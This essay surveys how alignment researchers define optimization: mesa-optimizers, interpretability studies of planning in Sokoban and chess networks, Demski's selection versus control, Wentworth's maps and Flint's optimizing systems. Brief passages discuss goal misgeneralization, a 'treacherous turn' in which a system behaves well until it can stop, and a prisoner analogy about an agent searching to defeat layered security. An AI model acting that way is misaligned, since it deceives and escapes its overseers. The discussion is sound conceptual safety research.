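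### Whether people qualify

Hubinger and colleagues use people as their main example of mesa-optimization. Evolution selected brains for reproductive success, but those brains pursued their own objectives, and people sometimes decide not to have children. Barnett replied that people clearly don't meet the definition of an optimizer. He argued that a brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives, spends most of its effort coming up with them, and gives us little reason to think it compares them using an explicit objective function.

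Filan raised a similar doubt on AXRP, describing a life spent largely on autopilot: jumping at loud noises, keeping appointments, cooking when hungry. Hubinger agreed that searching before every muscle movement would take far too much computation. But people sometimes compare long-term strategies and can use the results to change their habits. Hubinger concluded that people are mesa-optimizers, though "relatively non-central" ones.

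Research in cognitive science supports this mixed picture. According to Millidge, people's behavior is almost entirely amortized when a task is familiar or they are multitasking, but they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy.

A commenter on Barnett's essay used three prisoners to argue that a small amount of search is enough to defeat layered security. Alice thinks only about escaping. Carol reads, works and chats, and would leave only if she happened to find an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day, but spends the other hour watching the guards and thinking hard about how to get out. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each 90 per cent reliable. Carol has a 99.999 per cent chance of being held, because all five layers would have to fail by chance for her to get out. Alice or Bob will eventually arrange for all five to fail together.

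Bob's life is much more like Carol's than Alice's, but a prison architect should treat him like Alice. The example answers the complaint that most human behaviour isn't search, since the definition doesn't require all of a system's behaviour to come from search. It doesn't resolve Barnett's doubt about the objective, because Bob's wanting to escape doesn't mean his brain contains a function that scores every plan.

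### The turn to behaviour

Barnett wanted to stop relying on the definition and speak of "malign generalization" instead. This happens when a system trained on one objective produces some other outcome in use, one so bad that its developers would rather it had failed completely. One of the paper's co-authors replied that Barnett's definition gives up too much because it doesn't mention goals. The co-author was happy to drop the claim that trained agents are optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that their goals can differ from the reward.

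Later experiments largely took this route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explain that researchers at first had no examples of mesa-optimizers, so they studied whether a learned goal could differ from the training signal. The paper cites *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco and colleagues, 2022) and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022). An experimenter can study this in an agent such as Barnett's key collector by changing the environment after training and watching what the agent competently pursues.

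This made the problem much easier to study, but it left open what an optimizer is. It also requires running the agent in the kind of situation where it might go wrong, which Filan had hoped to avoid.

### Looking for search in trained networks

Hubinger said in 2021 that nobody could look inside a model well enough to know whether it was searching. Researchers have since made more progress with small networks that play games. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push may make a level impossible. The agent learned from reward alone, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure.

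The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the agent's internal activity whether it would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Across the board, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the agent sometimes abandoned a blocked route for a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before playing, its plans became more accurate.

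A classifier may pick up information that a network contains but doesn't use, so Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plans. They designed 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without edits, the agent took the short route. Edits to its last layer made it take the long walk in 98.8 per cent of attempts and the long push in 80.6 per cent. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively. The internal plans therefore guide the agent's actions.

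This is good evidence of an internal search through options, but the definition also requires an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an objective in a network of the same design. They found that 59 of the 96 channels in the network's memory stored planned routes. Erasing what these channels had carried over from earlier steps reduced the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels.

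Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network built a route. Positive activity spreads outwards from boxes and targets, while obstacles create negative activity that travels back along a route and removes it. When two routes compete, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other. The researchers compare this activity to a learned estimate of value, and conclude that mesa-optimizers exist.

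The network fits the definition closely but not perfectly. During training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, so it should prefer short routes, and it generally does. But the network's activity doesn't measure route length. The network usually picks a short route because it extends routes a few squares at a time, and the short one connects first. The preference is therefore built into how the search runs and doesn't appear in any score. On a strict reading of "explicitly represented", the network represents getting boxes to targets but not doing so quickly, so a description of its represented objective would leave out its preference for short routes.

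Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with an external tree search, but the network also plays well alone, and Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that it internally represents predicted future moves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek worked out which move the network would have output if it had stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move.

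The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. A classifier could recover the third move of the winning line with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles that the network solved. But 87 per cent of the puzzles required a sacrifice, and the last layers tended to favour safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of them. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved, so the caution is sometimes useful.

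It is hard to say what this network's mesa-objective would be. Another part of the network estimates the chance of winning, and in 97 per cent of the puzzles that estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network played. The network contains look-ahead and a way to evaluate positions, yet its output follows neither. It also may not be searching in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because looking ahead along one good line doesn't show that it compares many lines. Even if it is searching, their definition doesn't specify how far the search has to control what the system does.

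Language models that reason in writing can list their options in plain text, which seems to make them easier to inspect, but the text alone doesn't show what objective, if any, they used to choose among those options. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that models considered while playing four-in-a-row. The models looked less far ahead than people do, and those that looked further ahead didn't play any better once the researchers controlled for how many alternatives they considered. A model can therefore write out a deep search that makes no measurable difference to how well it plays.

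## Splitting optimization into selection and control

A system can also steer events very effectively without searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization* defined an optimizer by its internal search. Shortly afterward, in June 2019, Demski replied in *Selection vs Control* that people were using "optimizer" for two different kinds of thing, selection and control. The search-based definition covers only selection. Demski thinks Armstrong's complaints about Yudkowsky's measure need better formulas, whereas this problem needs different concepts. The essay explains the difference between selection and control through examples and doesn't define it formally.

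### Many tries or one path

Demski's typical case of selection is simulated annealing. A program that uses it to lay out a circuit board generates a layout, scores it, alters it and scores it again. Early on, the program accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck, and after many rounds it outputs a single layout. The program can generate any layout in the space and measure its quality. A layout's score doesn't depend on which ones the program tried before, and the bad ones do no harm because nobody builds them. The simplest kind of selection is a filter, which accepts or rejects each candidate once, and natural selection achieves far more by filtering repeatedly.

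The typical case of control is a heat-seeking missile, which uses sensor readings to steer. It flies only one path. Each turn affects both where the missile ends up and which turns it can make later, and once the full result is known, it's too late to try another path. *Control vs Selection* (2024) contrasts the missile with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back. Someone with that device could find the target by selection, visiting one place after another.

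This difference matters for Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose the annealing program has 4,096 possible layouts and outputs the fourth-best. Four in 4,096 is one in 1,024, so the program scores 10 bits. Anyone who has the list of layouts and the scoring rule will get the same score. Demski calls this "fairly objective". "Fairly" is needed because someone still had to choose the list.

There is no such list for the missile. It never took the paths it supposedly improved on, so scoring it requires deciding what would have happened otherwise. As with the drive to the airport, the score depends on the baseline. The same hit might score 10 bits against random steering but only 2 against flying straight ahead, and no fact about the missile determines which comparison is right. A controller also need not contain an objective, so an observer may have to infer one from its behaviour, or choose one and measure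 the controller against it. Altair's difficulty with imagining the world without an optimizer therefore applies mostly to control.

### From the bottle cap to the chess program

Demski considers five systems to ask when a powerful controller becomes an agent. The bottle cap may do its job very well, but it has no meaningful sensors or actuators (parts that act on a system's surroundings), and it does the same thing whatever happens.

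A thermostat adds a feedback loop. It senses the temperature and turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm. Real thermostats store the target temperature, but a similar device could have so many sensors and corrections that no single part of it represented a target.

Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats that achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent internal representation of a target.

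The guided missile also has a simple model of the world, which it can use to track its target. Demski suspects that it plans its course with formulas rather than by comparing alternatives, but isn't sure that real missiles work this way. A missile that does plan this way has no mesa-objective, because it doesn't search, even though it reasons explicitly about how to reach an objective that it represents.

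Over a whole game, a chess program is a controller because it can't take back a move, but its search for each move is selection. Demski considers using selection inside a controller this way the best known way to build a very powerful controller.

| System | Senses and corrects | Represents a target | Models the world | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No | No |
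| Plant | Yes, in complex ways | Not apparently | Not apparently | No |
| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Simply | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the chess program meets the search-based definition. Demski agrees that it is clearly agent-like, but thinks systems become agent-like earlier in the series. The plant is the hardest case for drawing the boundary at an explicit objective, since it seems more agent-like than a thermostat but has less of an internal target.

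The boundary between selection and control matters for safety because a controller could push powerfully towards the wrong result without searching. Demski thinks such a system might be severely misaligned but wouldn't explicitly plan a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it has a chance to stop. But he says nobody understands these systems well enough to be confident about this.

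A co-author of the mesa-optimization paper replied in the comments that the paper focused on search because selectors probably behave more coherently than controllers in unfamiliar situations. The co-author had low confidence in this reason. Because behaviour causes the damage, the co-author would have preferred a purely behavioural definition, but the team hadn't managed to find one.

Demski largely agreed, but pointed out that a controller like the missile could be both simple and coherent. It has a model of the world and uses it to pursue an objective without search. If a training method tried to prevent mesa-optimizers by limiting the processing power available for search, it could still produce this kind of controller.

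The co-author doubted that the missile's method would work for harder tasks, such as choosing a good target in an area and then evading countermeasures. However, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, an AI that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, do well in fairly complex games without any built-in search. The co-author thought it unlikely, though not implausible, that they had learned to search internally. The experiments on Sokoban networks have since made internal search more plausible for such agents, but don't show that every hard task requires it.

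Demski also suggests that someone could invent a measure of "control power", which would give bottle caps a very low score and thermostats a high one even though neither searches. The essay doesn't propose a formula. One candidate would be to give a system sensor readings from another occasion and see how much worse it does. A bottle cap has no readings to replace, so it scores zero. A thermostat that acted on July's temperatures in January would leave the house cold, so it scores well. But this test would still credit Filan's liver with optimizing a bank balance, because a liver that responded to somebody else's blood might soon kill its owner. The test would also need a rule for choosing the other occasion, since a thermostat might do just as well with yesterday's readings.

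### Looking for the dividing line

The quality of the feedback might separate selection from control. If scoring an option takes no resources, a program can score them all and output the best. The more resources scoring takes, the fewer options the program can try. If scoring takes infinite resources, the program has to pick a good option without scoring any, which is pure control.

Demski finds this appealing but has counterexamples for both selection and control. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, estimates the slope from a small sample of the data, so its feedback is imperfect. A chess program can't calculate the true value of a move, so it approximates it by searching the replies. Both still seem to be selection. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer, meanwhile, is just as much a controller as one with a noisy thermometer.

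Another possible criterion is whether early choices affect later ones. A chess move can rule out other moves for the rest of the game, but trying one circuit layout leaves all the others available and just as good. Demski argues that the other options also remain available in gradient descent, even though the algorithm only tries small changes to its current guess.

The multi-armed bandit, the problem that the UCB algorithm addresses, blurs this line. A gambler faces several slot machines without knowing their average payouts, which differ. Playing one machine doesn't change what any of them will pay later, so by the criterion this is a selection problem. Demski considers it control because the gambler really wins or loses money on every play. If there are only 100 plays, each one used to test a bad machine could have been used on a better one.

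This suggests asking whether only the final result matters, as in an *offline* algorithm, or every result along the way, as in an *online* one. A developer can let gradient descent run for millions of steps before it does anything useful, but would hesitate to run it on a live website, where performance could get much worse before it improved. By this test, the bandit problem counts as control, as Demski wants.

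The criterion also helps explain a mismatch in reinforcement learning. Researchers developed it with online learning in mind, but they often use it offline, to produce an agent whose performance during training doesn't matter. Demski was therefore less surprised when black-box optimization, which uses only each candidate's score, beat reinforcement learning on some problems.

Demski calls this the best definition so far, but evolution is a counterexample. It seems to be an obvious case of selection, yet it looks much more like an online algorithm than an offline one. A commenter argued that natural selection isn't a good example of selection, because it can only modify organisms that already exist, an organism's success depends on what evolved before it, and the current organisms matter rather than some final output. Of the features in Demski's description of selection, the commenter found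 that only direct feedback clearly fits. Demski presumably sees evolution as selection because it tries many variants and keeps some of them. If so, the features that occur together in simulated annealing can occur separately elsewhere, and a definition has to specify which of them is essential.

The remaining proposal is that selection describes what happens inside a system, while control describes how effective the system is when judged from outside. On this view, a selection process must try options and evaluate them, but a controller can contain anything as long as it works. However, researchers can view either kind of system from inside or outside. They view a training algorithm from outside when they ask how well the network it produced does on new data. They view a controller from inside when they look for its beliefs, goals and plans, or imagine what these would be if it had any.

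Selection and control might then be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. The co-author liked this idea and loosely matched it to the paper's terms, with the mesa-objective coming from viewing a trained system as selection and the behavioural objective from viewing it as control. But the two views don't apply equally well to every system. Anyone can ask how well a chess program controls a game, but a thermostat contains no list of options, even if we describe it as choosing between them. Demski ended the essay "still somewhat confused" about the issue.

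### How each contains the other

Some of the confusion between selection and control arises because real systems combine them in several ways. A controller that searches inside a model can do one well and the other badly. For example, a delivery robot with an old street map might select the best of a thousand routes on the map but fail to follow it because a bridge along the way no longer exists. Demski compares confusing selection with control to confusing a map with the territory it describes.

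Selection can also produce a controller that does not itself search. A developer may train a network to control a robot by testing the network in a physics simulation, which is cheaper than using a real robot. Evolution does something similar in the real world, testing genes by whether the organisms that carry them survive.

A good search algorithm also needs something like control. Each evaluation uses computing time that the algorithm can't get back, so it has to choose well what to try next. The goal of this inner controller is to quickly find whatever the search is looking for. Some algorithms even build a model of where good options are likely to be. If each real test is very expensive, as when engineers crash-test cars, it may be worth searching that model for the most informative test. In that case, the controller running the selection process also uses selection itself.

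### Maps and territories

Wentworth turned Demski's comparison with maps into a separate distinction in *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021). Suppose someone wants to pick from a pile the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed a reference weight. They could search in the territory by comparing each rock with the reference on a balance, discarding those that are too heavy, and keeping the heaviest of the rest. They could also search in a map by first weighing all the rocks, entering the weights in a spreadsheet, and running the same procedure on the numbers. The only extra step is then to find the chosen rock again.

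A map takes work to make, but it can serve many tasks, including ones nobody had in mind at the time. A commenter pointed out that if the rocks are already in order of weight, a new reference needs only a few comparisons. With 1,000 rocks, it would take about 10, while the original procedure needs at least 1,000. But a mislabelled rock or a badly calibrated scale could spoil the spreadsheet, while the balance doesn't depend on accurate records. A map also helps only if it contains the right information. Another commenter noted that a list of weights is no use to someone who later wants the most beautiful rock.

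Wentworth thinks this is usually the right distinction underlying selection and control, because alternatives to what actually happened exist only in a model. Evolution samples only a tiny part of the space of all DNA sequences, though it may seem to search the whole space. But the two distinctions don't always match. Evolution searches the territory, since it works on real organisms, yet Demski classes it as selection. The person with the balance also seems to be selecting in Demski's sense, since they try each rock and keep the best.

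One reader doubted that the distinction was real, because a map is also physical and the two searches differ only in where they store information. That is true of the spreadsheet, but the distinction is still useful because people can use a stored model to answer questions about rocks that nobody is currently weighing. In practice, it is hard to recognize a map inside a physical system, and Wentworth leaves open how to do so.

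### Overlapping categories

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, kept the contrast between inside and outside but dropped Demski's definition of control. In a review of *Selection vs Control*, Shimi called search "internal optimization" and used "external optimization" for Flint's optimizing systems, which move robustly towards a small set of configurations. Shimi considered internal optimization a subset of external optimization. A commenter objected that a search with a wrong model of the world, like the robot with the old map, may not optimize anything outside itself. Shimi answered that the program's own variables still converge on a solution. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that Shimi had redrawn the system's boundary to include only the computer and not its surroundings.

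Demski also moved to overlapping categories when applying the split to trained networks in 2020. A mesa-searcher is a mesa-optimizer in the search-based sense. A mesa-controller is any trained system that steers effectively towards an objective, including mesa-searchers and systems that use thermostat-like rules or have memorized good strategies. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* doesn't separate the two because some methods fall between brute-force search and a lookup table, such as Newton's method, which still goes through possible solutions one by one, and calculus, which can find an answer directly. Demski would include the whole range rather than decide where search stops.

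Richard Ngo, who also works on alignment, objected that "mesa-controller" then covers any highly competent policy and suggested saying "competent policy" instead. Demski responded by excluding systems that are totally *myopic*, such as a program that answers each question well but doesn't steer the world in any particular direction, but wasn't sure how to define this. Another possibility in the same essay is to require a separate representation of the goal, with or without search. The missile would qualify and the plant apparently wouldn't, which would put the boundary in the middle of the series.

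A more recent division, between selective and predictive optimization, has a similar name but a different purpose. Raymond Douglas, a researcher who studies agency, makes it in *Optimisation* (2026). Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics through selection, whereas a hacker breaks into a secure system by predicting what will work. People tend to infer intent from success, and Douglas warns that this can mislead them. Something shaped by selection may reliably reach an outcome without intending it, and may do badly in new conditions.

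Douglas counts behaviour as predictive if the system makes predictions itself or if somebody who makes predictions designed it. A thermostat therefore goes with the hacker, and so does a bottle cap. The three distinctions classify familiar cases as follows:

| System | Demski (2019) | Wentworth | Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in a chess program | Selection | Map | Predictive |
| Thermostat | Control | Territory | Predictive, through its designer |
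| Natural selection | Selection | Territory | Selective |

No two columns divide these systems the same way. Demski groups the chess program with natural selection because both try out options, while Wentworth and Douglas separate them because only the chess program looks ahead in a model.

Douglas lists gradient descent as selective, but a commenter objected that it has no pool of candidates, competition or rejection. The commenter added that training a language model with an evolutionary method, which does have these things, leads to different behaviour than training it with gradient descent. If so, the two kinds of training may generalize differently, even though Douglas puts them in the same category.

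One reply was that gradient descent resembles natural selection because both make local changes with little or no foresight. On this view, every possible small step is a candidate, and the steepest is selected. But Flint's square-root program follows the slope and never tries a step the other way. If the steps it could have taken count as rejected candidates, then so do the turns a heat-seeking missile could have made, and the missile would also count as a selector.

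## Defining an optimizing system by robust convergence

Alex Flint's definition avoids the problem of deciding which turns a missile has "rejected", because it doesn't depend on how a system arrives at its result. It depends on where the system ends up from many different starting points, and on whether it still ends up there after someone interferes. In June 2020, in *The ground of optimization*, Flint defined an *optimizing system* as a physical system that meets three conditions:

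1. It tends to move towards one of a set of configurations, the *target set*.
2. It does this from any configuration in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*.
3. It keeps moving towards the same target set when something disturbs it on the way.

The target set has to be small compared with the basin. It can still contain many configurations, and a disturbance may change which of them the system reaches. The system must withstand at least one kind of disturbance, but not necessarily every kind.

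### Why the definition covers whole systems

Flint applies the conditions to a whole system, such as a team of builders together with their bricks, or a computer together with the number it is computing. None of the conditions mentions an optimizer, and Flint doesn't assume that an optimizer can be separated from what it works on.

This approach responds to a problem in the theory of agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate model of all of it. She is also made of the same kinds of parts as the world, so it can change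 her too.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" and find the same assumption throughout the best theories of rational choice. For Alexei, optimizing means taking a function from actions to rewards and picking the action with the highest reward. Emmy has no such function. She takes only one action, and that action is another fact about the world that contains her.

Suppose Emmy can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. A common way to evaluate the other choice is to calculate the probability of each result given that she takes the five:

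P(result | takes five) = P(result and takes five) / P(takes five)

Both probabilities on the right are zero, so the calculation has no answer. Demski and Garrabrant concluded that nobody could yet say, even in theory, what optimization is for an agent like Emmy.

Flint attributes such problems to starting from an optimizer that is separate from its world. They resemble Altair's difficulty in imagining what would have happened without the optimizer, a comparison that Flint's definition doesn't require. His definition does depend on what the system would do from other starting points, which may never occur, but an experimenter can often set them up and watch.

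### The square root of two

Flint's first example is the square-root program. Since the slope of (x² − 2)² is 4x(x² − 2), each step produces:

new guess = x − step size × 4x(x² − 2)

Flint's code uses a step size of 0.001, so the program needs more than 300 steps to get from 1 to 1.41. With a step size of 0.05, the guess follows the same pattern in four steps, moving from 1 to 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410. Each further step removes about four fifths of the remaining error.

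Flint finds it remarkable that someone can open the running program with a debugger, overwrite the guess, and still get the right answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable in use. The square-root program doesn't store its earlier guesses, so overwriting the current one has the same effect as restarting from the new number.

According to *The ground of optimization*, the starting guess can be any number whatsoever, and the basin includes every number that the computer can represent. This isn't quite true, as a few cases with a step size of 0.05 show:

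| Guess overwritten with | Next three guesses | Where the program ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.675, 0.883, 1.099 | The square root of two |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | Minus the square root of two |
| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393 | Minus the square root of two |
| 4 | −7.2, 64.6, about −53,750 | Nowhere |

At 0, the guess is on top of a hump between two valleys, where the slope is zero. Flint's code stops when the slope is nearly zero, so it would stop there without reaching a valley. A tiny nudge is enough to prevent this, since a guess that starts at 0.001 reaches 1.409 in about 25 steps.

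The other valley has its lowest point at minus the square root of two, whose square is also 2. A guess of −1 ends up there. At 3 the slope is 84, so the program subtracts 4.2 and lands on −1.2, in the wrong valley. At 4 the slope is 224, so the program overshoots to −7.2. The function is even steeper there, and every later jump takes the program further away.

With this step size, any start between 0 and about 2.65 leads to the positive root, and any start beyond about 3.46 in either direction diverges. Between 2.65 and 3.46, the root reached alternates as the starting point increases. A start at 3 ends at the negative root, but a start at 3.4 jumps to −3.1, then to 1.62, and ends at the positive root. *Predictability and unpredictability in optical system optimization* (2007) describes a more extreme case. When local optimization algorithms are tuned only for speed, their jumps can take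 almost identical starting points to different solutions, which gives the basins a fractal-like shape.

Smaller steps make the basin larger but not unlimited. With Flint's step size of 0.001, a run starting at 100 jumps to about −3,900 and then diverges. Gradient descent can also overshoot on a convex function, which has no separate valleys to get stuck in, although Flint writes that it will certainly reach the lowest point eventually. On x⁴, with a step size of 0.05, a run starting at 4 jumps to −8.8 and then to about 127.

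The program is still an optimizing system, because we can correct the description. We could define the basin as the numbers between 0 and 2.65, for a step size of 0.05. We could also count both roots as targets, which would bring −1 and 3 into the basin but leave out 0 and 4. Unless the basin and targets are specified, "it recovers from disturbances" means little, because the program still converges reliably when the guess is changed to 3, but to the wrong number.

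Flint accepts that every basin has an outer rim, and says that an optimizing system "dies" when it goes beyond the rim of its basin. In these terms, an existential catastrophe is life on Earth going beyond its rim.

### A house, a tree and a ball

Flint imagines builders in a sealed chamber with construction materials, a blueprint, food, beds, lighting and a power source. The contents of the chamber tend towards an arrangement that includes a house matching the blueprint. If someone gets in at night and removes a wall, the builders put up a new one the next day. The basin consists of arrangements with living builders and usable materials. Thoroughly scrambling the atoms in the chamber would move it outside the basin, because no builders would be left to rebuild the house.

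The house wouldn't last forever either, because the power source would eventually run out, and in the very long run the chamber would contain only a uniform gas. Flint suggests assuming that power comes from outside, or judging a system only up to some chosen time. *Defining optimization* raises a similar problem about ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out over the whole state space, and suggests that optimization can be a temporary property of a path.

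Flint's main example of optimization without an optimizer is a tree in a sealed region 100 metres on each side, with fertile soil below and suitable air above. Nearly all arrangements of the region's atoms would produce a hazy gas, a tiny fraction would include soil, and a still tinier fraction would include a living tree. The basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree, even if the tree is still a seed in the ground. The target set contains the arrangements in which the tree has grown as large as its biology and surroundings allow. This set is large because branches can divide in many ways, but it is a minute part of the whole space.

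Someone can move the soil around, strip some leaves or cut off a branch, and the tree will keep growing towards its full size, though with a different shape. Flint adds that a tree cut down at the base will sprout a new trunk. This is true of willows, but most pines would die, so the basin also depends on the species.

Flint concludes that a tree doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that it optimizes. Natural selection helps explain how the seed came to exist, but it isn't what makes this particular tree grow taller inside the region. DNA is a better candidate for the optimizer, since it stays the same throughout the tree's life and microscopic damage to it can disable the tree. But each cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects. Flint leaves open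 whether optimization requires an intention, but suspects that people expect one because they think of their own minds as having a single centre.

A ball in a valley is a much weaker optimizing system. It rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone pushes it on the way, but changing it into a cube or putting a barrier in its path would stop it.

Flint then adds an intelligent robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier, the robot can lift the ball over it. The basin and target are unchanged with respect to the ball's position, but the system can now overcome many obstacles that gravity alone could not. Flint sees a continuous range of increasingly robust systems between the ball alone and the ball with the robot, with no sharp line where optimization begins.

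### Billiard balls, satellites and attractors

Billiard balls bouncing around a table also eventually come to rest. But if someone moves one a few inches while they are bouncing, the balls will probably stop in a very different arrangement. Flint finds no small set of arrangements that they reach regardless of the disturbance, so the table isn't an optimizing system.

A satellite in orbit is more predictable, since a small push changes its path only a little. But it has no tendency to return to its old path, so Flint does not consider it an optimizing system.

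Later, however, *The ground of optimization* uses a satellite in orbit to illustrate an attractor, the mathematical term for a target set. The attractor is meant to be a limit cycle, in which a system settles into repeating the same series of states. This conflicts with the earlier passage, which seems to be right. A limit cycle has to draw in nearby paths, but a satellite that gets pushed just repeats a different orbit. The pendulum of a working clock would be a better example. After a moderate push, its swing gradually returns to its usual size, because friction removes the extra energy and the clock's mechanism replaces only what the normal swing loses.

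Flint acknowledges that an optimizing system is very close to what mathematicians call a dynamical system with one or more attractors. Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) defines a basin of attraction as the set of all starting points that lead to the same final state. Its example is a swinging pendulum that isn't attached to a clock, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts. Like the guess of 0, a rigid pendulum balanced exactly upright is an exception, because it would stay there.

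Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Flint's essay, called the condition about disturbances redundant. If a disturbance leaves a system inside its basin, the system will by definition still head for its target set. For example, overwriting the square-root program's guess is the same as starting it from a different guess. Flint had been unsure whether mathematicians study attractors that involve only some of a system's dimensions, such as the position of a ball but not its shape. Kosoy replied that this is completely standard. On this view, the definition isn't especially new, and its value depends on what people can do with it.

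### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint proposes three scales for comparing optimizing systems. One is *robustness*, which is how many dimensions of a system someone can disturb, and how far, without changing where it tends to go. A self-driving car may still reach its destination after someone moves it to another street, but not after someone changes critical code in its computer.

A system can become more robust in one respect and less in another. Adding the robot to the valley helps the ball get past barriers, but it also creates many new ways for a microscopic change to ruin the result. A single altered bit in the robot's memory could leave it useless, while almost no change that small would stop a ball from rolling downhill. Flint calls the system with the robot more robust, which is reasonable if barriers are more likely than damaged memory. A single robustness score would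 depend on how much weight each kind of disturbance is given.

*Duality* is the extent to which one can divide a system into an engine that does the optimizing and an object that it optimizes. A robot moving a vase is highly dualistic. The robot can still complete the task if someone shifts the vase, but a small change to the robot may halt the process. A tree is not dualistic, because no part of it is a separate engine that optimizes the rest.

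*Retargetability* is the extent to which a microscopic change can give a system a different target set while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase to another room just as reliably. Generally, no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different place in its valley. A tree is in between, since giving it leaves of a new shape would require altering the genes in all its cells at once, though one alteration would have been enough when the tree was a single fertilized cell.

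Flint thinks retargetability may be related to what people mean by an agent. If small changes can redirect a system without weakening it, people may be able to find a change that makes the system pursue their goals. The same property makes mistakes dangerous. Reversing one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley, and it would overcome barriers as skilfully as before.

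These scales are informal. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Vika and Kumar define robustness and retargetability for Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton like the simulated worlds in Oesterheld's work, and apply the definitions to a few simple examples. They expect the same approach to work in most settings where an agent is part of its world.

Flint also relates optimizing systems to AI systems, using a classification by the researcher Eric Drexler, who argues that the most economically important AI systems are not goal-directed agents. A network that identifies faces in photographs is an AI system but not an optimizing system, since it turns each photograph into an answer and doesn't steer anything towards a target. A robot whose goal is to move a ball to a certain place is an agent and part of an optimizing system. Flint intends optimizing systems to be a broader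 class than agents and a narrower one than AI services, but Flint's example of an optimizing system without an agent is a tree, which isn't an AI system.

### The verdicts on the cap and the liver

For the bottle cap, Flint takes the system to be the bottle, the cap and the water, and its configurations to be the possible positions of the water molecules, inside or outside the bottle. The basin and the target set are both the set of configurations with the water inside. The system doesn't count as an optimizing system because there is no larger basin from which it moves into the target set. It stays where it is, like a rock on a beach whose molecules remain stuck together.

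Flint's second reason is that a water molecule has no tendency to go back in if someone moves it out of the bottle. Flint notes that this restates the first reason. If escaped water did return, configurations with water outside the bottle would belong to the basin, and the basin would be larger than the target set.

One can reach this verdict without inspecting the cap for an algorithm or considering who designed it, but it depends on Flint's description of the configurations, which readers have questioned. The verdict is different for the imaginary superintelligent cap if it climbs back on after someone pries it off. Configurations with the cap off then belong to its basin, so the system of cap and bottle qualifies as an optimizing system.

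For a similar reason, Flint does not count the universe as a whole as an optimizing system. It is moving towards maximum disorder, but almost all of its possible configurations are already at or near that state, so the target set takes up nearly the entire basin. At most, Flint would call the universe an extremely weak optimizing system.

Flint answers the liver example differently, taking the system to be a person who is trying to make money, along with the rest of the economy. The basin is the set of configurations in which the person is healthy and has this goal, and the targets are those in which the person's bank balance is high. Since a balance can always be higher, Flint describes a continuous gradient rather than a fixed end point. The person can overcome a fairly wide range of obstacles, so the whole system is an optimizing system.

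But Filan had asked about the liver, not the whole system. Flint replies that optimizing systems don't generally divide into an optimizer and a thing it optimizes, so the question of whether one organ is the optimizer need not have an answer. A car can't move without its fuel pump, but it would be a mistake to ask whether the pump is the true source of the car's motion. Flint would ask only whether the whole system is an optimizing system.

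In a comment under the essay, Filan replied that a liver clearly should count as an optimizer, since it performs various tasks fairly reliably and keeps conditions in the body steady (homeostasis). The original question was rhetorical and concerned only whether a liver optimizes its owner's income, to which Filan's answer was no.

Flint's test seems able to support both parts of this reply if it is applied to a smaller system, such as the liver together with the blood. The liver helps bring the blood's chemistry back into a narrow healthy range from a wide variety of starting conditions, and it removes the alcohol if its owner drinks a glass of wine. This system is also fairly dualistic, with the liver as the engine and the blood as the object. But if a thief takes money from the owner's account, only the larger system recovers, because the owner, unlike the liver, can respond to the theft.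 Flint is right that the larger system needn't contain a single part that is *the* optimizer, but some questions about its parts can still be answered.

### How the approach differs from Yudkowsky's

Yudkowsky's measure scores a result that has already happened, while Flint's definition also depends on what the system would do from other configurations.

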